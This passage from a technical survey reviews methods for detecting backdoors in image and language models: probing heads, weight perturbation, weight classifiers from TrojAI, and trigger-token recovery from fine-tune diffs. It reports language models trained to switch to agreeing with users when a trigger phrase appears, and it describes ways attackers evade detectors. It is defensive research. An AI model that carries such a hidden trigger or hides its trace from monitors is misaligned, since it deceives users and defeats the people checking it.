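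The test feeds random vectors directly into the head, usually averages the probability of each class, and flags the network if the highest average exceeds a threshold. It needs no pictures and takes about 13 milliseconds per network. Yu and colleagues chose the settings for each architecture using 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, then tested others:

| Backdoored networks | Number or share flagged |
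|---|---|
| Main test set | 99.03% of 4,850 |
| Patch triggers, 1% of training data poisoned | 43 of 48 |
| Weights edited directly, without any training data | 64 of 64 |
| Head kept clean, CIFAR-10 | 15 of 140 |
| Head kept clean, traffic signs | 7 of 140 |

The test also flagged 9 of the 426 clean networks in the main set, or 2.11%. If 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor, about 4.5% of the models it flagged would actually have one. The test could still be a useful first screen because it takes so little compute.

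Class imbalance could explain part of the main result. Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data by default. On CIFAR-10, relabelling that many pictures raises the share with the target label from 10% to nearly 20%, and a clean network trained on similarly unbalanced data might also favour that class. The team varied the target class to reduce the effect of imbalance, but they don't report a comparison with such clean networks. However, imbalance can't explain the result for networks with edited weights, because those edits used no data, so the enlarged region is not just a by-product of poisoned training.

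A backdoor doesn't require this enlargement either. The inequality also holds if earlier layers move triggered pictures into the target class's existing region, and then the head doesn't have to change. The test failed on most networks with a clean head, although their backdoors still worked. When the team fed its random vectors into the network one block earlier, the detection rate rose to 92% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on traffic signs, so the enlargement apparently existed there instead. However, the team reports no false positive rate for the earlier block, and the best place to probe may vary between backdoors.

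The region of input space that activates a backdoor can be tiny. Suppose a trigger is a colour patch of three by three pixels, described by 27 numbers, and it works if each number falls within a particular tenth of its range. A random image has a probability of $10^{-27}$ of containing this patch in a given place, so finding it by sampling random images is infeasible. Random vectors deeper in the network can activate the backdoor only if the layers from that point on respond to much more than the exact trigger.

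Some backdoors make the target class less dominant by another measure. *BARBIE*, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, blends the representations of two pictures and measures how much of the second it takes to change the label. A high score means the first picture dominates the output. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, the average scores for two classes were 0.52 and 0.44. Pictures with a patch trigger that worked on every class scored 0.65, which fits the idea that a backdoor enlarges the target class. But the average was only 0.17 for a trigger that varied from picture to picture, and 0.35 for one designed to make triggered and clean representations similar. A detector that flags only unusually high scores would miss these two.

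Zhang and colleagues therefore learn a range of normal values from clean networks and flag deviations from it. They report lower false positive rates than competing methods in tests on more than 10,000 models. When Yu and colleagues compared this method with their own, it wrongly flagged 59% of 232 clean networks. They suggest its scores were unreliable because their clean networks, trained from scratch with different seeds, varied too much. The thresholds in Yu and colleagues' method might have the same problem on networks from another source.

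If a backdoor has several target classes, or its poisoned pictures all have correct labels, there may be no single class that attracts random vectors. For these cases, Yu and colleagues compare a network's responses across all classes with the average for clean networks. This version flagged 86 of 88 networks whose poisoned pictures had correct labels, but also 3 of 30 clean ones.

### Switching the backdoor on without its trigger

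A defender can search for the small weight change that most increases a network's errors, rather than adding random noise. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen in repeated small steps to increase errors on a few clean pictures. These errors spread over many classes in a clean network but tend to collect in the target class in a backdoored one, because strengthening the existing link between trigger and target is an efficient way to cause errors.

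Repeated searches on the same network gave quite different results, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They fitted a mask to pick out the features that support correct answers, then classified the pictures using only the remaining features. This barely affected clean networks but made backdoored ones assign pictures to the target class more often. The combined test detected 290 of 300 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, covering five attacks and three architectures, without flagging any of 60 clean ones. With only 60 clean networks, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 5%. The test also detected all 20 networks with a backdoor designed to make triggered pictures resemble clean ones inside the network, while four of the five other methods detected none of them.

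*CLIBE* applies a similar idea to language classifiers whose trigger is a writing style or sentence structure. Such triggers are difficult to find by searching for words, because the words change from text to text. The method works as follows:

1. Take a few reference texts that the network assigns to one class.
2. Slightly change the attention weights in one layer until the network assigns these texts to another class. Attention weights control how the network combines information from different words.
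3. Run the changed network on other texts from the original class and measure how consistently it misclassifies them.
4. Repeat this for every pair of classes, and flag the network if the misclassification is consistent enough for any pair.

If the changed weights have switched on a backdoor, they should affect the new texts much as they affected the first few. In a clean network, the change is more likely to work only on the texts used to find it. In tests on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers, the average AUROC was above 0.98. The test missed more of the weaker backdoors, flagging 95% of networks with an attack success rate of 95% but 80% of those with a success rate of 82%.

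*CLIBE* supports this with a theorem about a two-layer text classifier trained on artificial data, in which a positive output means the target class. After any weight change up to a certain relative size, a clean network's output stays below about −0.5 on nearly all non-target inputs. For a backdoored network, some change within the same limit raises the output to almost 1 on nearly all of them. The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible parameters on both clean and poisoned data, so it describes an idealized version of the usual way of planting a backdoor.

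Any network will output the target class if its parameters are changed enough, for example by raising the bias $b_t$. The test works only if a backdoored network needs a smaller change than a clean one, or if the change carries over better to new inputs. A trigger detector doesn't guarantee either. In the quadratic neuron, a trigger of size $A = 5$ makes the squared term about 25 times larger than a typical ordinary input does. Increasing both $u$ and $\beta$ by 30% makes the term only 2.2 times larger, so ordinary inputs would still not activate the detector.

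Small changes can compound in a deep network. If each of 18 layers amplified a signal by 30%, the signal would leave the last layer about 110 times stronger. Real layers also mix and suppress signals, but this illustration suggests that sensitivity to weight changes depends on the network's depth and on how strongly the trigger must activate the hidden rule. The experiments don't separate these factors. They also used backdoors planted through training, so they don't show whether a directly edited network would be equally sensitive.

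The test in *CLIBE* depends less on where the backdoor lies than probing the head does. It still worked when the layer it examined had clean weights. Changes in that layer also affect activity in later layers, so the test can detect a backdoor that lies elsewhere.

For models that write text, the defender must choose which behaviour to look for. *CLIBE* attaches a toxicity classifier to the model's output and looks for a weight change that makes the model produce toxic text. This worked on models with around a billion parameters. Detecting a backdoor that switches the output from English to German would require a different classifier. The method also has difficulty detecting backdoors that produce one fixed piece of text.

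### Subtle triggers can leave prominent neurons

Attackers often try to make a trigger hard to see, for instance by slightly warping the whole image instead of adding a patch. This can make the backdoor easier to find inside the network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that attacks with inconspicuous triggers or activations still produced prominent neurons that the backdoor depended on. Defences that prune or retrain a network's parameters could easily weaken these backdoors.

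Xu and colleagues conjecture that when a trigger changes the image only slightly, it needs more influential features to force the wrong answer. The single-neuron theory is consistent with this. For a fixed attack success rate and little poisoned data, the product $\beta A^2$ stays roughly constant, so halving the size of the trigger makes the curvature about four times larger. Halving the trigger also requires the attacker to poison about 16 times as many examples.

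Measurements from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues point the same way. After fitting their mask, they measured the network's loss when it used only the features that the mask had left out. A higher loss means that these features push the network more strongly towards wrong answers:

| Trigger | Loss from the remaining features |
|---|---|
| Visible patch | 0.26 |
| Image blended into the picture | 0.20 |
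| Slight warping | 2.34 |
| Pattern that varies with the picture | 2.25 |
| Slight change in colour values | 2.80 |

The two older triggers, the patch and the blended image, had the weakest internal features although they were more visible. Some detectors designed for subtle triggers therefore did badly on them. One caught all 20 networks with the colour trigger but only 5 of 20 with the patch and none of 20 with the blended image. Its search for backdoor features didn't limit the size of the mask. When Xu and colleagues added a limit, it caught 18 networks with the patch and all 20 with the blended image.

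Prominent neurons are common in these experiments, but a backdoor doesn't require them. Xu and colleagues also show that an attacker who controls training can make these neurons less prominent, enough for the backdoor to resist many of the defences that rely on them.

The success of pruning doesn't show that influential neurons can identify a backdoored network, because clean networks have them too. For instance, a clean network may have neurons that respond to a feature found in only one class. To use influential neurons for detection, a defender would need to know how often they appear in clean networks.

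## Can a classifier trained on many networks recognise a backdoored one?

One detection method is to train many clean networks and a similar number of backdoored ones, then train a classifier to tell them apart. This can work very well when the suspect network comes from the same training pipelines as the examples. In the TrojAI programme, classifiers that used only the networks' weights often reached an AUROC above 0.95. But in one round, the hidden test networks differed from the labelled ones in their triggers and other properties, and one of the best of these classifiers scored 0.52, close to chance.

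The defender turns each labelled network into a feature vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from it. She doesn't have to guess in advance what trace a backdoor leaves, which helps because plausible guesses can be wrong. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. The average size of the weights was no better than chance at distinguishing clean from backdoored image classifiers, although one might expect a backdoored network to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. When they gave a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the size of each block of weights separately, it classified 64% of held-out networks correctly. The sizes therefore contain some information about the backdoor, although Huster and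 colleagues have no strong explanation for why.

### Learning which inputs to try

Some early classifiers of this kind used a network's outputs instead of its weights. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which feeds the same set of inputs, called queries, to every network and joins the outputs into a feature vector. Training optimises the queries and the classifier together to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. Universal Litmus Patterns, which appeared a few months earlier, are a small set of images optimised in a similar way. A query doesn't have to contain the trigger, as long as it draws different outputs from clean and backdoored networks.

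*TEN-GUARD* (Hossain and Oates, 2024) tested Universal Litmus Patterns on networks from the first TrojAI round and measured an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.82, depending on the architecture. The paper's own method records the final-layer activations of many networks on example images and flags a network whose activations correlate significantly with those of a backdoored one. It scored 0.83 to 0.89. The test groups were small (one had 38 networks), and the 95% confidence intervals for the two methods' accuracy overlapped.

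### The same network with its neurons in another order

Using the weights themselves as features causes a difficulty that outputs don't have. Take a network with two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For example, a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output might have incoming weights $(2, -1)$ and outgoing weights $(3, 5)$. Listing the neurons in the other order gives incoming weights $(-1, 2)$ and outgoing weights $(5, 3)$. The output is still the sum of the same two terms, so it is the same for every $x$, but all four numbers in the classifier's feature vector have changed. A layer of 512 hidden neurons can be ordered in about $10^{1166}$ ways, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them.

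Suppose a backdoor always gives one of the 512 neurons an unusually large outgoing weight. That neuron is at any given position in only 1 of 512 backdoored networks, so the weight at that position has an AUROC of about 0.501. If the defender sorts the weights by size, the large one always comes last, where a classifier can easily find it.

Sorting also loses information. After sorting, the example network has incoming weights $(-1, 2)$ and outgoing weights $(3, 5)$. So does $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is a different function.

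Networks fine-tuned from the same base model seldom need sorting, because they all start with their neurons in the same order and fine-tuning changes the weights very little. Huster and colleagues compared fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks came from a TrojAI round on street scenes, and the others came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition with 250 labelled networks for each of four tasks.

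| Networks | Starting weights | AUROC unsorted | AUROC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Base model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Base model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
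| Street scenes, vision transformer | Base model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting greatly improved the result on three of the four tasks with random starting weights. It seems to have worsened the result on the fine-tuned networks, but it is unclear by how much, because the sorted version scored 0.99 on the official test for the same round.

A TrojAI team from SRI, a research institute, tried a different solution. It built classifiers whose output cannot depend on the order of the neurons. For example, a second-order polynomial in three numbers has 13 coefficients, but if it must give the same value for every ordering, only four remain free:

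$$a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\,\Bigl(\sum_i x_i\Bigr)^2.$$

The team stacked layers built from sums of this kind. On networks that detect malware in PDF files, a version that learned from the raw weights scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that received only histograms of the weights and related quantities. The raw-weight version needed too much memory for larger networks. Another team reached 0.99 in the same round with simpler statistics.

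### The linear weight classifier

Huster and colleagues asked whether a flat boundary in parameter space could separate clean networks from backdoored ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Group the networks by architecture and train a separate classifier for each group. Leave out any block of weights whose size varies within the group, such as a final layer that depends on the number of classes.
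2. If the networks share a base model, subtract its weights from theirs.
3. If the networks started from random weights, sort the numbers within each block.
4. Divide each block by its standard deviation.
5. Train a small classifier on each block alone and keep the 25 blocks that do best on held-out networks.
6. Within those blocks, calculate how well each single weight separates the two groups, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
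7. Fit a logistic regression to the features that remain.

If $x$ is the list of selected features, logistic regression estimates the probability of a backdoor as

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}},$$

where training chooses the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$. A penalty keeps the coefficients small, and the team chose its strength by repeatedly holding out 10% of the labelled networks.

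Subtracting the base model does nothing on its own, since it moves every point by the same amount, but it helps when combined with step 4. Leaving out the subtraction reduced the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.90 on a round of object detectors, and from 0.97 to 0.90 on a question-answering round. This is probably because the standard deviation of a fine-tuned block mostly reflects the base model's weights, which are the same in every copy. After subtraction, dividing by the standard deviation evens out how far each network moved during fine-tuning and keeps the pattern of movement.

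With so many weights and so few networks, some weights will separate the two groups by chance. Suppose a defender has 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks with ten million weights each, and the backdoor affects none of these weights. If the weights vary independently, about 1,000 of them will still have an AUROC of roughly 0.8 or more, or 0.2 or less. A linear classifier with 1,000 features can also separate almost any 50 networks perfectly, even if the labels are random. Results are therefore informative only on networks that were not used to select the weights or train the classifier.

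### How weight analysis did in TrojAI

In TrojAI, each team received labelled networks and submitted a program, which NIST ran on hidden networks on machines with no internet connection. The programme's 27 datasets covered image classifiers, object detectors, language classifiers, question-answering models, agents in simulated environments, malware detectors and large language models. The networks ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters.

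Reese and colleagues report results for two methods that use weights alone. One is the linear classifier. The other, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), trains a random forest or a similar classifier on statistics of each layer, such as its minimum, maximum, mean, norms and singular values. The last column gives the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the public leaderboard, whatever its method.

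| Round | Task | Layer statistics | Linear classifier | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | | |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Simulated agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Simulated agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
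| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | | |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | | |

Huster and colleagues ran almost the same procedure in every round, while most competitors tailored theirs to the task. It worked on images, text and simulated agents, which is evidence that planting a backdoor often leaves a regular pattern in the weights. ICSI's method was also fast, processing all the networks in most rounds in less than an hour, although round 13 took about 34 hours.

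Both methods did poorly in round 13. Huster and colleagues report that only one technique in that round scored above 0.8, and it used trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, particularly as the networks grew larger, while weight analysis did best on small networks with a good reference set.

The scores also don't show how much accuracy varied between networks within a round. In round 11, one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 networks but only 67% of the MobileNets. In round 15, the better detectors correctly classified 94% of the MobileBERT models and 74% of the TinyRoBERTa models. In round 10, they correctly classified 94% of networks trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% of those trained for longer. These figures cover several kinds of detector, including some that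 don't rely on weights.

Such differences are hard to turn into general rules. Less accurate networks were harder to judge in an early image round, but more accurate networks were harder to judge in a later one. The TrojAI evaluators estimate that the settings they controlled in the early round allowed about 900 million different networks, of which they tested about 300.

### Large models and small training sets

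When ICSI kept the dataset and the trigger type fixed, detection was less accurate on larger networks. This may be because a backdoor can be spread over many small changes in a network with far more parameters than its task needs, but requires larger, more visible changes in a network that needs nearly all its capacity. Huster and colleagues saw something similar in round 9, where question answering was the hardest task and their classifier did better on the less complex Electra and DistilBERT models than on RoBERTa.

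Reese and colleagues warn that other causes could produce the same trend. A larger network has more features, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid fitting noise. Architectures also differ in ways other than size.

The shortage of labelled networks is itself a serious obstacle. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 for each architecture. In round 9 they had only about 23 per combination of task and architecture, and many of their classifiers did poorly. After they added the networks from the official test set and evaluated on a separate holdout set, every classifier scored at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. TrojAI's two detection rounds on large language models provided only 12 and 11 labelled models. That is too few to tell whether backdoors leave no regular pattern in the weights of these models or whether the classifiers had too few examples to learn from.

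Each additional example network costs money to train. The evaluators needed 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train one of the simpler networks, such as an image classifier. Training fifty would take 250 to 500 hours, and a different architecture would need its own set of examples.

Fine-tuning with adapters may reduce this cost for language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which TrojAI used to plant some of its language-model backdoors, leaves a base model's weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

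$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

A low-rank adapter adds the product $BA$ to a weight matrix $W_0$ in the base model. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Training many labelled adapters for one base model therefore takes a defender less computation than retraining the whole model many times. If the suspect adapter comes as a separate file, she also already has the difference from the base model. If it has been merged into the model, she can recover $BA$ by subtracting $W_0$ from the merged weights.

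Adapters have a symmetry of their own, and sorting doesn't remove it. For any invertible 8-by-8 matrix $M$,

$$(BM)(M^{-1}A) = BA.$$

Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes every non-zero number in the adapter's file but leaves the model the same. A classifier should therefore use the product $BA$ or its singular values, which measure how strongly the product acts along each of its main directions. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight non-zero singular values for each weight matrix it changes. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the singular values either, but they don't record which directions the adapter acts on, and a backdoor may be visible only in those directions. An adapter classifier also depends on the base model, since the same behaviour on another base model requires a different change to the weights.

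### Why a good score may not transfer

A classifier of this kind learns to estimate a likelihood ratio between two particular training pipelines, one that makes the clean examples and one that makes the backdoored ones. If half the labelled networks are backdoored, a well-fitted logistic regression has

$$w^\top x + b \approx \log\frac{\Pr(x \mid B)}{\Pr(x \mid C)}.$$

The classifier's estimate may be poor for a network from a different pipeline than the one that produced its training networks. A new architecture usually makes the feature vectors impossible to compare. A new base model, dataset or learning rate changes the distribution of features for both clean and backdoored networks, and a new way of planting the backdoor changes the distribution for backdoored networks, $\Pr(x \mid B)$.

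Changes in how networks are trained and changes in how backdoors are planted cause different errors. Suppose the classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for clean networks and 4 for backdoored ones. With a threshold of 2, the false positive rate is 2.3% and the detection rate is 97.7%. Now suppose a different learning rate raises every score by 2. Half the clean networks are now flagged as backdoored, but the AUROC is still 0.998 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. This failure wouldn't show up in a benchmark that reports only the AUROC. If a new method of planting backdoors changes only weights that the classifier ignores, the backdoored networks will score like clean ones and the AUROC will fall to 0.5.

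To test their classifier on an unseen trigger, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The trigger was a checkerboard pattern in some of the backdoored networks and a faint watermark in the others. The classifier learned from clean networks and networks with one trigger, then had to recognise networks with the other.

| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | AUROC unsorted | AUROC sorted |
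|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The sorted version transferred well, so it must have learned more than the traces of one trigger. The unsorted version did very poorly on these networks even when the trigger stayed the same, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer. But the test changed only the trigger, keeping the same pictures and architecture as in training, and both triggers worked on every triggered input.

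Round 13 was a harder test because its labelled and hidden networks differed in more ways. All seven versions of the linear classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.56. ICSI scored 0.75, so the weights still held some usable information, and the linear classifier failed partly because of its method. Huster and colleagues conclude that their classifier is sensitive to major changes in the distributions of clean and backdoored networks.

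The TrojAI evaluators also tested detectors from three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on networks from the other rounds. One team's December detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of networks with each new round, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of examples. In the February round, some detectors did better on the labelled networks than on hidden ones, a sign that they had partly memorised their training set.

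The evaluators also tested the teams' detectors on networks that TrojAI had excluded because their triggers worked too seldom. For question-answering models, the AUROC typically fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, four detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the 12 official test models, but the worst of the four fell to about chance on another small set, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. With so few models, both the perfect scores and the size of the drop are imprecise.

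Features that describe what a network does may transfer better than its weights. SRI's team studied agents that move through a simulated world containing lava. It measured how each agent's preferences between actions, and its estimate of future reward, respond to small changes in what the agent observes in ordinary situations. A classifier trained on these measurements scored 0.99 on round 14 and 0.98 on the randomised worlds of round 16, without retuning. The linear weight classifier scored 0.89 on round 16, even though its training networks came from that round. The two rounds were closely related, so these scores don't show that the method would work on a different kind of agent.

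An attacker who knows the classifier may also change a network's weights so that they look ordinary to it. Reese and colleagues list this as a weakness of weight analysis, and add that the method cannot produce direct evidence such as a working trigger. They suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and then searching the suspicious networks for a trigger. Even for a network from a familiar pipeline, a classifier trained on equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks overstates the risk if backdoors are rare. If 1 in 1,000 networks is backdoored, an output of 95% corresponds to a probability of about 2%.

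## What can be read from the weights of a single suspect model?

A defender without a collection of labelled networks can still examine the suspect's own weights if she has something to compare them with. She can compare the weights for each class in an image classifier with those for the other classes, or compare a fine-tuned language model with its base model. Both comparisons have exposed ordinary backdoors, and researchers have recovered a word of the trigger from the weights of small language models. But an attacker who knows which comparison the defender will make can often defeat it, sometimes without weakening the backdoor.

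### The last layer of an image classifier

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, explain why poisoned training should raise the target class's weights in the last layer, which gives a picture with internal representation $h$ the score $w_i^\top h + b_i$ for class $i$. For one training example, gradient descent changes the weights of class $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h,$$

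where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the example has that label and 0 otherwise. The bracket is positive only for examples labelled $i$. In most networks a ReLU comes just before the last layer, so $h$ contains no negative numbers. Examples of a class therefore push its weights up, and all other examples push them down.

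A picture of a cat with the trigger added still has most of a cat's features, but it is labeled as the target class. If the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of every class, the target's weights rise for the features of cats, dogs and everything else, while each other class's weights rise only for the features of its own pictures. The weight changes sum to zero across the classes because the labels and the predicted probabilities each sum to 1, so a rise in the target's weights is matched by a fall in the others'. Two backdoored speech-recognition networks showed this pattern, with a higher average weight for the target class and a lower one for the other classes than in a clean network.

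Fields and colleagues average the weights of each class and apply Dixon's Q test, a standard test for one outlier in a small sample:

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}.$$

If five classes have averages of −0.010, −0.008, −0.007, −0.005 and 0.010, then $Q = 0.015/0.020 = 0.75$. Published tables give thresholds for $Q$, such as 0.468 for eight classes at 90% confidence, so a defender can run the test without any other networks.

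The paper evaluates the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. With a threshold of 0.38, the test missed 2% of the networks with patch triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Reducing the false positive rate to 1% raised the share of missed networks to 8%. Triggers that applied a colour filter to the whole picture were harder to detect, but the paper gives conflicting figures for them. At a false positive rate of 9%, the share of these networks missed is 2% in the text and 16.3% in the table of error rates. The table's figure is more plausible, because the table also shows the test missing 4.7% even at a threshold that flags 44.6% of clean networks.

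The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The backdoor had raised the target class's weights, but they started so low that the class still didn't stand out. A defender with a clean copy of the network could have seen the increase.

### The anomaly depends on the architecture

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, ran the 2021 test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. They adjusted its threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset, but it detected only 64.08% of the backdoored networks and flagged 11.43% of the clean ones. Architecture made a large difference. With the same CIFAR-10 images and patch triggers, the test detected all 32 GoogLeNets and 31 of 32 ResNet-18s, but none of the 32 PreActResNet-18s, which use the same kinds of layers as ResNet-18 in a slightly different order.

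Not every change that can favour the target class shows up in its average weight. In one ResNet-18, the target's average weight hardly stood out, but its bias was the largest of any class. In two PreActResNet-18 networks, the target had an unusually long tail of low weights, which pulled its average down.

Yu and colleagues therefore built DFBScanner, which calculates up to 62 statistics for each class, including the average, spread and length of its weights, its bias, and the angle between its weights and those of other classes. The program combines these into one score per class and compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean networks. On the same 1,410 networks, it detected 97.17% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it detected 97.22%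 of the backdoored networks but wrongly flagged 4.19% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 1 in 1,000 networks had a backdoor, only about 2% of the networks it flagged would have one.

DFBScanner also needs labelled networks. The team used 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones to choose the statistics and thresholds for each architecture and dataset, so its results may transfer poorly for the same reasons as a weight classifier's. In a test closer to practice, they set no threshold in advance. They added one backdoored network for each combination of architecture and dataset to the clean networks, then flagged those least similar to the rest. This found all 18 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one of the 382 clean ones. The approach requires many similar networks, most of them clean, so a public repository that held such a collection could use it, but the buyer of a single network couldn't.

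Both teams also tested backdoors designed to evade their detectors. When Fields and colleagues trained networks to keep the target's average weight ordinary, clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and many of the target's weights gathered at the same slightly negative value, which was itself conspicuous. Keeping the last layer clean was more effective, reducing DFBScanner's detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. These backdoors had attack success rates 8 to 9 percentage points lower and clean accuracy 2 to 3 points lower.

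### Why a base model helps

A language model produces text instead of choosing among a few classes, so its backdoor may not have a single target class that an outlier test could find. If the suspect is a fine-tuned model, however, the defender may be able to subtract the base model's weights, leaving only the change that fine-tuning made. This change is so small that a pattern within it is hard to see in the full weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that an ordinary fine-tune changed the matrices by only about 0.06% to 0.11% of their size.

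The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights includes everything that fine-tuning taught the model, legitimate or not. Even unrelated fine-tunes of one base model change its weights in partly similar ways. To find what is unusual about a particular fine-tune, a defender therefore also needs some clean fine-tunes for comparison.

### Naming a trigger word without running the suspect

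Khilar, an independent researcher, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggested an answer, and the models gave the correct one regardless. But if the question began with a trigger, such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user's suggestion. Khilar then tried to name a token of the trigger from the weights alone.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give a reason to expect that the trigger would stand out. Training changes a matrix by a sum of products,

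$$\Delta W = \sum_p g_p h_p^\top,$$

where $h_p$ is the vector that entered the matrix at position $p$ of the training text and $g_p$ is the correction that training made there. If $x$ is the vector for some token, then

$$\Delta W x = \sum_p g_p\,(h_p^\top x),$$

which is large if $x$ resembles vectors at positions with large corrections. In a backdoored model the correct output depends on whether the trigger is present, so the trigger's tokens should be at such positions. The resulting pattern in the weights is a trace of the model's trigger detector.

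Khilar's method works as follows:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in its vocabulary, placing each one after five neutral openings such as "She explained that". Record the average vector $x_l(k)$ with which token $k$ enters layer $l$.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect. The base model's weights cancel, because both models contain them.
3. For each token, measure how strongly the difference $\Delta W$ acts on it, by averaging the length of $\Delta W x_l(k)$ over the matrices that receive the layer's input. Call this average $\sigma_l(k)$. The attention matrices and the other input matrices of a layer have separate scores.
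4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and calculate the mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ of each token's score.
5. Convert the suspect's scores into standard scores, $z_l(k) = (\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k))/s_l(k)$.
6. Take each token's highest standard score over ten groups of matrices in the early layers, discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the top token.

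The comparison with clean fine-tunes is essential because raw scores mostly reflected the base model, as shown by a correlation of 0.78 between those of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. For example, if a common token scores 12 in the suspect and clean pairs average 11.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard score is only 0.4. If a trigger token scores 3 and clean pairs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standard score is 10. In a test on three backdoors, the standard scores identified all three triggers and the raw scores identified none.

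Khilar committed to this procedure in writing, then ran it on backdoored models with newly invented triggers. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 models. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M, which has about 360 million parameters, and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, which is similarly small but has a different architecture. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained similar phrases followed by honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting unusual phrases.

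The 14 models had only six different triggers. Khilar had also used the GPT-2-medium triggers to help choose which layers to scan, so those six results are not a fully independent test. One correct token is still useful to a defender. In six other backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

### Hiding the trace

Khilar also trained backdoored models with a penalty on the trace that the method looks for. The method found the trigger in both models trained without the penalty, but missed both triggers at all four penalty strengths tested. Even with the penalty, the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%. The test was small, with one training run for each trigger and strength.

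The penalty didn't erase the trace completely. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one group of matrices, but another token had the highest score overall. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each of the ten groups. For one of the two triggers, the reported first place was in layer 12, deeper than the method normally scans. It is also unknown how many false leads such a list would produce on clean models.

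The method also failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had disguised the scanned layers and the backdoor lay deeper. Scanning every layer from 0 to 20 didn't help, because layers without the backdoor often scored higher than layers with it.

The trace shows that the model learned something about a token during training, but not that a backdoor still works. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack success rate was still 97%. One model had lost its backdoor altogether, but the method still recovered its trigger. A defender has to try the recovered phrase to find out what it does.

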